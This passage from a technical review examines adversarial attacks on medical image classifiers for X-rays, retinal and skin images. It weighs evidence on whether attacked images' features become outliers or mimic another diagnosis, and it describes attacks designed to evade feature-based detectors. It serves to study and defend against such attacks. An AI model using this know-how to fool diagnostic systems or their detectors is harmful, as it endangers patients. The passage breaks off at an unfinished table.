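| Skin | Deep features | 98.65 | 99.77 | 99.48 | 99.78 |
| Skin | Kernel density | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Skin | LID | 64.83 | 95.37 | 92.72 | 95.90 |

Deep features alone never scored below 98.65%, and kernel density never scored below 99%. LID did worse, especially against FGSM, where it fell to 64.83% on skin images. This may be partly because its detector had one input per layer and at most 426 clean skin images to learn from. By contrast, on small photographs and digits, LID beat kernel density against every attack that Ma, Li and colleagues tried.

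Ma and colleagues also trained detectors on images attacked with FGSM or PGD and then tested them on the other three attacks. Every combination on every task scored exactly 100%. This would be important if it held up, since a hospital can't know in advance which attack it will face.

The reported 100% score on an unfamiliar attack probably doesn't hold up. Ma and colleagues trained the detectors on all the held-out images and then tested them on the same images carrying a different attack, so each detector had already seen every clean test image with the label "clean". They also credit the result to the rounded-feature detector in the text but to the deep-feature detector in the caption. The result is odd for either one, because switching to an unfamiliar attack should not have improved the scores. On new skin images with the same attack as in training, the deep-feature detector scored 98.65%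 to 99.78% and the rounded-feature detector 86.53% to 95.45%.

### Why the features would end up outside

Ma and colleagues suggested that attacked medical images become outliers because the network's response to medical images is simple. They averaged the output of a late layer over its channels to get a coarse map of where in the image the layer responds. In medical images the response often covered only a small region, so they believe even small distortions elsewhere in the map stand out. For photographs, they found larger active regions and less distortion. They also used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that most affect the output, and found that attacks moved the highlighted area from the lesion to places irrelevant to the diagnosis.

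This fits the detection scores, but the evidence is only a handful of example images. The maps also show regions of the image rather than of feature space, so a response confined to one corner doesn't imply that the 128-entry feature vectors of clean images are close together. Showing that would require measuring the vectors' spread.

Yao, He and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding*, give a more mathematical reason. With two classes, every step of the attack pushes the features along the same line. With more classes, the direction stays fixed only for features whose weight for the target class is at least as large as their weight for every other class. Yao and colleagues confirmed that the features changed in similar ways across attacks and from one iteration to the next. They conclude that the repeated push moves the features into regions where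 clean images rarely fall.

The proof establishes the direction in which the attack is optimized to move an image's features, but not how far they move. Clean X-rays that the network classifies as "normal" with very high confidence also lie in that direction. An attacked image becomes an outlier only if it moves past those X-rays or also drifts sideways. The direction alone implies neither, so measurements are still needed to determine whether attacked images are outliers.

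### Weak points in the 2019 evidence

The skin test set had only 107 images, and at 88% accuracy the network would have classified about 94 of them correctly. A detector that catches all 94 attacked versions could still miss about 3% of attacked images in general. The retinal test used 2,129 images, so it doesn't have this problem.

The chest X-ray classifier is more worrying. Its accuracy on clean images was 93.99%, but its AUC was only 61.25%, so it was not much better than chance at ranking an X-ray with pneumothorax above one without. Both figures can be true only if the classes are very unequal in size. Together they imply that one class, presumably "no finding", makes up at least 84% of the test images and about 90% of those the network classified correctly.

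This imbalance gives the detectors a shortcut. If 94 of every 100 correctly classified X-rays show no finding and an attack flips every diagnosis, the network labels those 94 as pneumothorax and the other six as "no finding". A detector that flagged every "pneumothorax" would catch 94% of the attacked images and raise a false alarm on 6% of the clean ones, for an AUC of 94%. It would score this well even if every attacked image had the features of an ordinary pneumothorax. With the published figures, the shortcut would give an AUC of at least about 90%.

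The random forest could easily have learned the shortcut, because the diagnosis is a weighted sum of the features it received. Kernel density also uses the predicted class. Even LID may be affected, because Ma and colleagues calculated it in batches of 100 images, and an attacked X-ray that landed among the rare pneumothorax cases would have few neighbours in its batch. Eleven of the twelve chest X-ray scores are still above 90% (the exception is LID against FGSM, at 78.40%), but much of the amount by which they exceed 50% may have nothing to do with outliers. The published figures for the retina and the skin don't imply a similar imbalance.

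Ma and colleagues trained every detector on both clean and attacked images, so a high AUC shows that the two sets differ, but not that the attacked images are outliers. Logistic regression on kernel density would score just as well if attacked images sat in unusually dense regions, because it learns from the training examples whether high or low density indicates an attack.

Feinman and colleagues checked the direction of the change in density, though on digits and small photographs. Depending on the attack, 90% to 99% of attacked digits and 70% to 99% of attacked photographs had a lower kernel density than their clean originals. They also followed a few digits through the steps of a BIM attack. Density with respect to the true class fell while density with respect to the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the step at which the prediction flipped. Feinman and colleagues took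 this to mean that attacked images move towards the wrong class without quite reaching it.

### Later tests

Yao and colleagues come closest to a replication. They used retinal photographs, chest X-rays and three-dimensional CT scans of brain haemorrhages, with a budget of 1/256 and the same general design, in which detectors are trained on one part of the held-out images and tested on another. Their attacks were PGD, CW and two variants of BIM, one that adds momentum to the steps and one that optimizes over shifted copies of the image. The AUCs were 98.8% to 100% for kernel density, 98.0% to 100% for LID and 99.8% to 100% for the Mahalanobis distance. A t-SNE plot of their pneumonia classifier also showed attacked images away from the clean ones.

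The shortcut can't explain these results. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) describes what appears to be the same public collection of chest X-rays, 73% of which show pneumonia. A detector that used only the predicted class would therefore score about 73%, whereas Yao and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector scored 100% against all four attacks. The test sets were again small, though. Judging by how Yao and colleagues split their data, they had about 220 retinal images, 320 X-rays and 74 brain scans.

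They also tried a score that ignores where the features lie. It drops 30% of the features at random, fifty times over, and measures how much the logits vary. Against PGD on chest X-rays its AUC was 49.2%, no better than guessing, while the Mahalanobis distance separated the same images perfectly. The network's output was no less stable for the attacked X-rays than for the clean ones, and only the position of their features distinguished them. This is probably the best evidence for the outlier view, at least for attacks that aren't designed to avoid detection. Yao and colleagues later built one that is.

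Other tests are less clear-cut. *Out of Distribution Detection and Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2021) found that, on two CNNs, the Mahalanobis distance detected attacked images of malaria blood smears better than LID did. In *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023) tested five detectors on lung CT scans, mammograms and brain MRI scans. A random forest on deep features, the kind of detector that had worked well in 2019, reached only 58.8% accuracy on mammograms attacked with FGSM at a budget of 0.004, where guessing gives 50%.

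That result isn't quite a failed replication, because the features came from DenseNet-121 while the attack targeted a different network, VGG16. An attack that changes VGG16's features need not change DenseNet-121's in the same way. The attacks were still detectable in the mammograms, since a CNN that Joel and colleagues trained directly on the images caught all of them with 100% accuracy.

More usefully, they found that the random forest's accuracy against BIM on brain MRI rose from 70.9% at a perturbation budget of 0.004 to 97.9% at 0.008. Ma and colleagues give no budget for their detection tests, so it is hard to say how well their near-perfect scores would hold for weaker attacks.

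The attack's stopping point also seems to matter. Ma, Li and colleagues tested two versions of BIM on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. Kernel density had an AUC of 98.70% when the attack always ran for 50 steps, but only 68.38% when it stopped as soon as the classification flipped. The iterative attacks that Ma and colleagues used in 2019 ran for 20 or 40 steps. Nearly all the diagnoses had flipped by then, so the attacks may have altered most images well beyond what a misdiagnosis required.

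In the most recent test, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska attacked two CNNs and a vision transformer on chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs, stopping each attack as soon as the prediction changed. Their own detector adds random noise to an image and flags it if the prediction changes too much. With one noise level for all models, it caught 94.8% of attacked images on average and wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean ones. They report that the Mahalanobis distance "performed well" on typical white-box attacks but was less accurate than the noise test on every model and raised more false alarms. They publish no figures for the Mahalanobis distance, so this is only weak support for the outlier view.

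Unlike these detectors, the one Li, Pan and Zhu (2020) built in *Defending against adversarial attacks on medical imaging AI system, classification or detection?* was fitted to clean images alone. They trained a ResNet-18 on 4,000 cross-sectional scans of the retina in four equal classes, then fitted a mixture of Gaussians (overlapping bell curves in many dimensions) to the clean features of each class. The detector rejects any image whose features are improbable under this fit. Because it is fitted without attacked images, it can succeed only if their features lie where clean features are rare.

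The detector partly succeeded, with an average area under the precision-recall curve of 0.852 against PGD with a budget of 0.005. This measure summarises the share of flagged images that are attacks as the detector becomes less strict. With 885 successful attacks and 1,000 clean images, random flagging would score about 0.47. The detector did best on abnormal blood vessel growth, at 0.897, and worst on diabetic swelling of the retina, at 0.802.

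The t-SNE plot from the same study is consistent with these middling numbers. Many attacked scans lie in the centre of the map, away from the clean scans of all four classes, and Li and colleagues expected their detector to reject these. Others lie among the clean scans. Li and colleagues call these "in-distribution" attacks and describe them as very close to clean images, so besides using the detector, they trained the classifier to label such images correctly.

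## The view that attacked images take on another diagnosis's features

Some of the attacked retinal scans in Li and colleagues' plot lay among clean scans, where an outlier detector has trouble finding them. According to the second view of the feature shift, attacks normally have this result. When an attack makes a network classify a pneumonia X-ray as "normal", the X-ray's features become those of a healthy chest, so the final layer gives the same answer as for a healthy patient. A detector that only checks for unusual features would then have little to find.

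### Following the features across a map

Foote, Asif and colleagues (2021), in *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, trained a ResNet-18 to detect tumours in small patches of breast tissue. A patch counted as "tumour" if it contained at least five tumour cells and as "non-tumour" if it contained none. The network had an AUC of 96%, but a version of PGD flipped its answer every time, even with a limit of half a grey level per pixel. The attack didn't fool a pathologist, who labelled the original and attacked versions of 20 tumour patches twice each. The pathologist recognised tumour in 35 of 40 viewings of the originals and 36 of 40 viewings of the attacked versions.

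Foote and colleagues then drew a UMAP plot of the penultimate features. Attacked tumour patches lay closer to the clean non-tumour patches than to the clean tumour patches, and the reverse held for attacked non-tumour patches. They also plotted one tumour patch after every step of the attack. Its points start among the clean tumour patches, move towards the non-tumour ones and end among the attacked patches that the network classified as non-tumour. They took this as evidence that the attack makes the network mistake one class for the other, rather than just adding enough noise to disrupt it.

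The plot supports only a weaker claim. The track ends among other attacked patches, and a point can be closer to one group than to another while being far from both. The patch also had to move somewhat towards the non-tumour patches for the network's prediction to flip.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack*, examined how the shift develops with depth by drawing t-SNE plots of features at three depths of a CNN that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant. Each plot included training images from both classes for reference. In deeper layers, clean test images lay closer to the training images, and the accuracy reported with the plots rose from 77.6% to 85.2%. Attacked images showed the reverse pattern in the deeper layers, with benign lesions where malignant ones should be and vice versa.

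The classification scores fit this reversal. A four-step PGD attack with a budget of 4/255 reduced accuracy from 87.5% to zero and the AUC from 74.4% to zero. An AUC of zero means that the network ranked every attacked benign lesion as more likely to be malignant than every attacked melanoma. For the t-SNE plots, Xu and colleagues used a budget of 10/255 and 60 steps, far more than the attack needed, so weaker attacks may not reverse the features as completely. They also attacked a retinal classifier, whose accuracy fell from 89.0% to zero, and a chest X-ray classifier, whose accuracy fell from 86.5% to 45.5%, but they drew no such plots for either.

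Xu and colleagues also visualized the response of a much earlier layer than those in the t-SNE plots. For a clean melanoma image, the layer responded mainly to informative areas, but after the attack it responded all over the image. The pictures can't show whether the melanoma was taking on a benign lesion's features at that depth, because they include no clean benign lesion for comparison.

### Copying the features of another patient's image

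Plots of ordinary attacks leave open how close an attacked image's features can get to those of a real image with another diagnosis. Shams, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?*, tried to get them as close as possible. Their attack takes an image $x$ and a target image $x_t$, usually from another patient with a different diagnosis, and minimizes the distance between the two feature vectors:

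$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|z(x+\delta) - z(x_t)\|^2$$

Like PGD, the attack takes small gradient steps and clips any pixel change that exceeds the budget, but its objective doesn't include the diagnosis.

Shams and colleagues fine-tuned MIL-VT, a transformer built for retinal photographs, on two datasets. APTOS 2019 has five grades of diabetic retinopathy, and RFMiD 2020 only distinguishes normal from diseased eyes. They also attacked MedViT, which combines convolution with attention, on the blood cell and skin lesion sets from MedMNIST. The table's match rate is the share of altered images that the network assigned to the target image's true class.

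| Images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Match rate | Cosine similarity to target | Cosine similarity to original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| APTOS 2019 | 81.3% | 5.0–6.0% | 73.9–76.4% | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| RFMiD 2020 | 87.2% | 26.0–27.0% | 73.0–74.0% | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| BloodMNIST | 91.1% | 17.8% | 85.5% | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| DermaMNIST | 74.3% | 51.5% | 73.5% | 0.87 | 0.28 |

The ranges cover two perturbation budgets, 0.02 and 0.10 of the pixel range, and two sets of features from MIL-VT. The results were almost the same at both budgets.

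The altered images stayed close to their originals. On APTOS 2019, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher for more similar images, was 42.55 dB between the altered image and its original, or a typical change of about two grey levels per pixel. Between the altered image and its target, it was 28.66 dB, or about nine grey levels. The altered photograph therefore looked like one patient's retina but had features much more like another's.

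A match rate of about 75% on APTOS 2019 is closer to complete success than it sounds, because the network graded only 81.3% of clean images correctly. Even if an attacked image had exactly the same features as its target, it would get the wrong grade whenever the network misgraded the target. Shams and colleagues report that they could match the features closely in all cases and blame the misses mainly on the classifier's own errors.

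The MedMNIST figures need more caution. If an image and its target have different diagnoses, the network can't assign the altered image to both classes, so accuracy after the attack and the match rate can't add up to more than 100%. They add up to exactly 100% on RFMiD 2020, as they should with two classes, but to 103% on the blood cells and 125% on the skin lesions. Many pairs in these last two sets probably shared a diagnosis. That would happen often if Shams and colleagues paired skin images at random, since about two thirds of those images show ordinary moles. Two moles with matched features then count as a success, although the diagnosis never had to change.

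Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) had earlier introduced this kind of attack for photographs in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*. They also checked whether the altered photographs' features were typical of the region of feature space they had moved to. On CaffeNet, an early CNN, an altered photograph had the same three nearest neighbours as its target in 71% of pairs, and at least two of the same neighbours in 95%. Shams and colleagues did not run this check on medical images.

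Another experiment by Sabour and colleagues limits what feature matching can prove. They attacked an untrained copy of CaffeNet with random weights. With a limit of ten grey levels, the attack closed about 88% of the distance to the target's features in both the trained and the untrained network. An attacker can apparently copy features in a deep network whether or not they mean anything. The results on retinal photographs therefore show that an attack can bring an image with one diagnosis close to the features of another, but not that the perturbation contains anything typical of the new diagnosis.

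### Nonrobust features

The idea that a perturbation does contain something typical of the new class comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They use "feature" in a wider sense than the entries of the penultimate layer, to mean any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and $f$ scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the class:

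$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A nonrobust feature helps predict the diagnosis in unaltered images, but an attack can reverse its correlation with the diagnosis. Suppose a faint texture scores +0.5 on average in X-rays with pneumonia and −0.5 in normal ones, so its correlation with the diagnosis is 0.5. If an attacker can shift the score by at most 0.2 toward the wrong diagnosis, a correlation of 0.3 remains and the texture is robust. If the attacker can shift it by 0.8, the correlation becomes −0.3 and the texture indicates the wrong diagnosis on average.

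Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the class, whether or not a person could see it. Ilyas and colleagues therefore argue that networks rely on nonrobust features, which predict the class but change under small perturbations, and that attacks work by switching these features to those of another class. On this account, a pneumonia X-ray altered so that the network classifies it as healthy contains a signal found in X-rays of healthy chests.

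### Training only on attacked images

Ilyas and colleagues devised a way to test this, and Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) applied it to five MedMNIST datasets in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*. They trained a WRN-16-8 CNN on the original images and kept the training images it classified correctly. For each one, they picked a random target class, used 100 steps of PGD with a budget of 4/255 to make the network output that class, and relabelled the perturbed image as that class. They then trained a new network from scratch only on these relabelled images and tested it on clean images with their true labels.

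To a radiologist, the new training set would look like the old one with the wrong labels. If the perturbations were arbitrary patterns that happened to fool the first network, the new network could learn to recognise them, but this wouldn't help it classify clean images, which don't contain those patterns. It can classify clean images better than chance only if a perturbation towards "normal" contains something that clean normal X-rays also contain.

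Accuracy was above chance on all five datasets. The new network reached 59.24% on PathMNIST, which has nine types of tissue, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing gives 50%. Both figures are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy on each class so that a common class can't dominate. Mouton and colleagues also avoided pre-trained weights, which would have brought in features from other images.

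The PneumoniaMNIST result may be the more impressive one, depending on whether the target class could match the true class, which Mouton and colleagues don't specify. If the two always had to differ, every pneumonia X-ray in the new training set was labelled "normal" and every normal one "pneumonia". A network that learned the visible signs of pneumonia from this set would get nearly every clean test image wrong. To reach 81.62%, it would have had to rely on the invisible signal, even though the visible signs fitted the training labels just as consistently. If the target could match the true class, about half the images kept their correct labels and the visible signs were uninformative.

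### Objections to the relabelling test

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that a new network may get some of its accuracy from robust features even when the target classes are random. Random relabelling removes any correlation between a visible pattern and the new label, but the attack can shift the pattern slightly towards the target class, which creates a weak correlation that the network can learn. Goh trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features of relabelled CIFAR-10 photographs, and it reached 23.5% accuracy on clean photographs, where guessing gives 10%. Goh compares this with 88% for the full experiment, but Ilyas and colleagues report 88% for a reduced version of ImageNet and 63.3% for CIFAR-10, so the share of accuracy due to leakage may be larger than Goh suggests.

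Giving every class a fixed target, such as labelling all cats as dogs, prevents this leakage because visible patterns then point firmly to the wrong class, and a small perturbation can't reverse them. With fixed targets, Goh's classifier scored only 6.81%, while the full networks of Ilyas and colleagues reached 43.7% on CIFAR-10. Mouton and colleagues report results only for random targets, so leakage could account for some of the 59.24% on PathMNIST, though probably not most of it.

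A different objection is that some attacks contain no class information. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built one by changing the objective of PGD so that the attack had to fool one network while ten similar networks still answered correctly. It fooled the first network 98.6% of the time but fooled a newly trained one in the same way only 0.8% of the time, whereas ordinary PGD did so 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling test with fixed targets, a network trained on the new attack's images scored 2.5% on clean photographs, against 23.7% for one trained on PGD images. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial perturbations exploit useful features.

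The share of ordinary attacks that lack class information seems to depend on the size of the perturbation allowed. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and averaged their outputs. If an attack changes a real property of the data, the other copies should react too. Crawford and colleagues measured how much the average output changed and divided that by the typical difference between clean images of the two classes.

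On CIFAR-10, 64% of successful attacks with a budget of 1/255 changed the average output by less than a tenth of that typical difference. The share fell to 40% at 3/255, 15% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Mouton and colleagues used a budget of 4/255 on images of the same size, so a fair number of their perturbations may have contained little class information, although the new networks evidently learned from the rest. These thresholds can't simply be applied to full-size scans. If every pixel has the same weight, a budget of 1/255 on a 299 by 299 X-ray moves a weighted sum 22 times as far as 4/255 does on a 32 by 32 image.

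### Networks that rely less on nonrobust features

If nonrobust features are real evidence about the diagnosis, a network that ignores them should do worse on clean images. Mouton and colleagues tested this with a form of adversarial training called TRADES, which adds a penalty to the usual loss whenever an attack changes the network's output:

$$L = \mathrm{CE}(y, p(x)) + \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\left(p(x) \,\|\, p(x+\delta)\right)$$

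Here $p$ is the vector of class probabilities, CE is the cross-entropy loss and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Mouton and colleagues set $\beta$ to 5 and used ten steps of PGD with a maximum perturbation of 4/255 during training.

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images in every dataset, by 2 to 12 percentage points. Accuracy dropped from 88.55% to 76.08% on PathMNIST, and from 82.90% to 72.60% on OctMNIST, a set of retinal cross-sections. Under AutoAttack, a strong combination of attacks, the adversarially trained networks kept between 57% and 74% accuracy, while the accuracy of the ordinary networks fell to almost zero.

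The ranking reversed when Mouton and colleagues tested the networks on images with blur, noise, changed contrast and other corruptions. Adversarial training raised accuracy on corrupted PathMNIST images from 24.89% to 45.78%, and on corrupted OctMNIST images from 27.72% to 60.90%. PneumoniaMNIST was the exception. The networks trained only on relabelled images did barely better than chance on most of the corrupted sets, so the invisible signal, though useful, seems to be easily lost.

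The theory of nonrobust features predicts the fall in clean accuracy, but this fall is weaker evidence for the theory than the relabelling test. Adversarial training also makes the learning problem harder, which could lower accuracy even if the network gave up no useful features. Mouton and colleagues also note that they used only one CNN design and images of 32 by 32 pixels, and that their corruptions were artificial, with no scans from a different hospital. They expect similar results for larger images and for transformers but haven't tested either.

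### Where the two views are compatible

The relabelling test examines what the perturbation contains, but it doesn't measure where the first network's feature vectors end up. A perturbation can switch real evidence from one diagnosis to another and still push the rest of the feature vector to unusual values.

Suppose a pneumonia classifier has only two features and diagnoses "normal" whenever the first is negative. Clean normal X-rays are centred on (−2, 0) and clean pneumonia X-rays on (2, 0), with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each direction. An attack moves a pneumonia X-ray from (2, 0) to (−1.8, 3). Its first feature is now typical of a healthy chest, and the classifier labels it normal with high confidence. It lies 3.0 from the centre of the normal group and 4.8 from the centre of the pneumonia group, so on a plot like that of Foote and colleagues it would appear closer to the normal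 group. But its second feature is six standard deviations from the mean of both groups. Its Mahalanobis score is about 36, against an average of 2 for clean X-rays, so a detector using that score would flag it.

Both views describe this X-ray correctly, so Ma and colleagues' near-perfect detectors don't contradict the reversed classes in Xu and colleagues' plots. Feinman and colleagues found that attacked images move towards the wrong class without quite reaching it, which fits both views. For photographs, *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that many attacked images had features far from those of their true class, and that the great majority were closer to the target class. These are again relative distances, so the attacked images could still be outliers.

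Xu and colleagues' chest X-ray results suggest that both happen at once. Their classifier can assign several of 14 findings to the same X-ray. After the attack, findings appeared together far more often, and Xu and colleagues report links between labels that didn't exist for clean images. The labels depend only on the features, so an attacked X-ray with a combination of findings that no clean X-ray receives must have features that no clean X-ray has. This evidence is suggestive at best, because their diagrams show only pairs that occur more than 3,000 times. Some of the links that seem new may have existed for clean images but been too rare to appear.

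The views do conflict over attacked images whose whole feature vector lies among the clean images of the wrong class, since a detector that works on features can't tell them from clean images. Their distances to the nearest clean images, compared with the usual distances within that class, would show how common such cases are, but none of the four medical studies reports these distances. The closest substitute is the cosine similarity of 0.84 on APTOS 2019. Two feature vectors of equal length with that similarity differ by 57% of their length, but Shams and colleagues don't report how far apart the feature vectors of two clean retinal images of the same grade usually are.

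## Whether the attack's objective decides where the features go

An outlier detector can catch an attacked image only if its features lie away from those of clean images. Yao and colleagues argued from the mathematics of ordinary attacks that they do. Their argument starts from the objective, the quantity an attack raises or lowers, which in all the usual attacks depends on the image only through the logits. The outliers may therefore arise because the objective leaves most of the feature vector unconstrained, in which case a different objective could move the features elsewhere.

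### The fixed direction

Take a network with classes 0 and 1, and an attack that tries to make it output class 1 by lowering the loss $L = -\log p_1$. The derivative of the loss with respect to a logit is the class's current probability minus the probability the attack is aiming for. The two probabilities add up to 1, so this is $1 - p_1$ for class 0 and the same amount with a minus sign for class 1. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features, with $w_{ik}$ the weight of feature $i$ for class $k$, so the derivative with respect to feature $i$ is

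$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = (1 - p_1)(w_{i0} - w_{i1})$$

The factor $1 - p_1$ is positive and the same for every feature, and the weights don't change during an attack. The gradient therefore keeps the same direction at every step and only gets shorter as the attack succeeds.

Suppose the network has three features, with weights $w_0 = (0.5, -0.2, 0.1)$ and $w_1 = (-0.3, 0.4, 0.1)$, so that $w_0 - w_1 = (0.8, -0.6, 0)$. The gradient is $(0.72, -0.54, 0)$ when $p_1$ is 0.1 and $(0.32, -0.24, 0)$ when $p_1$ reaches 0.6. The second gradient points the same way as the first but is less than half as long. The attack moves against the gradient, so every step pushes the first feature down and the second up. The third feature has the same weight for both classes, so the loss doesn't depend on it.

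*A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks* (Yao, He and colleagues, 2021), the conference version of this work, gets the sign wrong when it describes the result. It states that features rise most when their weight for class 0 is the larger one. The 2023 paper gives the correct sign.

With more than two classes, every non-target class contributes to the push on a feature. Each class's contribution is the feature's weight for the target class minus the feature's weight for that class, multiplied by that class's current probability. These probabilities change during the attack, so the push can reverse. Suppose a feature has a weight of 0.3 for the target class, 0.6 for class A and −0.2 for class B. While A has a probability of 0.8 and B has 0.1, the attack pushes the feature down, mainly to lower A's logit. Once A's probability has fallen to 0.1 and B's has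 risen to 0.3, the attack pushes the feature up.

The push on a feature always keeps its sign if the feature's weight for the target class is the largest of all its weights, as Yao and colleagues prove. By the same reasoning, this also holds if that weight is the smallest. If the weights were random and independent, one of these conditions would be met by every feature in a two-class model, half the features in a four-class model and a fifth in a ten-class model.

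### Why different attacks move features alike

Yao and colleagues checked the theorem on a two-class retinal classifier. Features with a larger weight for the target class than for the original class rose more under attack. The changes were also similar across attacks and across steps of BIM.

PGD and the per-pixel version of CW were bound to move the features in similar ways, because with two classes they take identical steps from the same starting point until CW stops. A shared direction would also explain why a detector that Ma and colleagues trained on one attack also worked on the others, although its perfect scores in that test are doubtful for other reasons.

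Yao and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 photographs, which have ten classes, but only for features whose weight for the target class is larger than their weight for any other class. If the weights were random, these would be about a tenth of all features, so the result doesn't show how similarly the rest moved.

### A push on the features is not a movement

The theorem covers only the push on the features. The attacker has to work through the pixels, which usually moves the features sideways too. Suppose the three-feature network has three pixels, and making each one a grey level brighter has these effects:

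| Pixel | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Margin for class 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −1 | 0 | +2 | +0.8 |
| B | 0 | +1 | +2 | +0.6 |
| C | 0 | 0 | −4 | 0 |

FGSM brightens A and B, both of which raise the margin, and leaves C unchanged. With a budget of one grey level, the features move by (−1, +1, +4) and the margin rises by 1.4. The third feature moves four times as far as either of the others, although it has no influence on the diagnosis.

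In a deep network, the effect of each pixel also changes as the image changes, so the features needn't move in a constant direction even though the attack always pushes them the same way. The steps of BIM are similar to each other, which suggests that the direction changes slowly in practice. Any steady sideways drift must come from the layers before the last one, which the theorem doesn't cover.

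### Whether clean images are rare in that direction

Even if the features moved exactly along the fixed line, they would become outliers only if clean images were rare there. A network trained long after it classifies every training image correctly often reaches a state called neural collapse. The features of each class shrink towards their class average, and the final layer's weights for a class point in the direction from the average of all images to that class average. With two equally common classes, the line $w_1 - w_0$ then runs parallel to the line between the two class averages, so the fixed push would move the features towards the middle of the wrong class, where clean images are common.

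Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested what attacks do to such networks in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*. They trained two CNNs on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs. They then attacked the training images with ten steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255, trying to make the networks classify each image as the next class in a fixed order, and every attack succeeded.

The clean class averages lay about 96 degrees apart. The average of the images that the attack pushed into a class pointed in almost the same direction as that class's clean average. Su and colleagues call this "cluster leaping". Random noise with a standard deviation equal to the attack's budget hardly changed the arrangement of the clean classes.

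The average feature vectors of the attacked and clean photographs differed in length, and the images sent to a class were more scattered than its clean images. Averaging also hides sideways movement that varies from image to image, because the differences cancel. The result therefore counts against inferring that features pushed in a fixed direction become outliers, but it doesn't show that a single attacked photograph would be indistinguishable from a clean one in its features.

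It may not carry over to medical classifiers either. Neural collapse describes the features of training images, and Su and colleagues confirm that it does not hold for test images, which the medical studies attack.

### How far past the boundary

The shrinking gradient doesn't make the steps of FGSM, BIM or PGD smaller, because these attacks use only the sign of the gradient at each pixel. A step taken when the network gives the wrong diagnosis a probability of 0.99 changes the pixels as much as a step taken at 0.1. The attack therefore continues after the diagnosis flips, within the perturbation budget, until it runs out of steps.

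The settings in the medical studies leave plenty of room for this. Yao and colleagues ran 100 steps of 0.02 grey levels at a budget of one level, and Ma and colleagues ran 20 steps of PGD, each a tenth of the budget. In both cases the steps add up to twice the budget. On Ma and colleagues' chest X-rays, PGD cut accuracy to 0.56% at a budget of 0.3/255, so an attack at 1/255 has over three times the budget it needs for nearly every image.

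A larger perturbation budget makes ordinary attacks easier to detect. When Yao and colleagues doubled BIM's budget on CIFAR-10 from 8/256 to 16/256, detection AUC rose from 76.4% to 87.5% with kernel density and from 91.4% to 99.0% with the Mahalanobis distance.

CW stops once the target class leads by a confidence margin $\kappa$, which Yao and colleagues set to the average gap between the two highest logits in each dataset. Their CW images should therefore have been about as confident as typical clean images. If attacked images became outliers only by overshooting along the fixed direction, CW should have been much harder to detect than PGD. On retinal images, however, the Mahalanobis distance scored 99.8% against CW and 100% against PGD, and kernel density scored 99.5% and 99.4%.

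This suggests that the sideways movement is the main cause. In the three-feature network, $p_1 = 0.1$ corresponds to a margin of −2.2. Suppose clean images of class 1 typically have a margin of 4. An attack that brightened pixels A and B until the margin reached 4 would move the third feature by almost 18, so a detector could still spot the attacked image even though the classifier's confidence was ordinary. To confirm the cause on real scans, researchers would need to split each measured shift into the part along $w_1 - w_0$ and the rest.

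The stopping point does affect how stable the wrong diagnosis is. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska stopped their attacks at the class boundary and found that random noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 of the pixel range almost always returned the prediction to the original class. Their noise test detected 93.1% of images attacked with FGSM, 95.1% with BIM, 95.6% with PGD and 95.4% with DeepFool, a method that moves an image to the nearest class boundary. These rates are close, so the choice of attack seems to matter little when they all stop at the boundary.

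The objective made a bigger difference in one test by Yao and colleagues. Their score based on dropping features at random did no better than guessing against PGD on chest X-rays but had an AUC of 98.3% against CW.

### When the objective includes the features

An ordinary attack's objective does not penalize sideways movement of the features. Yao and colleagues therefore tested an attack designed to change the diagnosis while keeping the features close to those of clean images from the target class.

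In the three-feature network, this means using pixel C. Brightening all three pixels by one level moves the features by (−1, +1, 0), so the third feature doesn't change and the margin still rises by 1.4. The retinal photographs and X-rays in this study had 196,608 pixel values each, compared with a few thousand features in the penultimate layer, so many perturbations may give the same diagnosis but different features.

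At a perturbation budget of 1/256, the PGD version of this attack changed the diagnosis on 99.5% of retinal images, 90.9% of chest X-rays and all the brain CT scans. The table gives the AUC, in percent, of five detectors that Yao and colleagues trained on ordinary PGD images. The last two are learned classifiers that take the features as input.

| Detector | Retina, PGD | Retina, features included | X-ray, PGD | X-ray, features included | Brain CT, PGD | Brain CT, features included |
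| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
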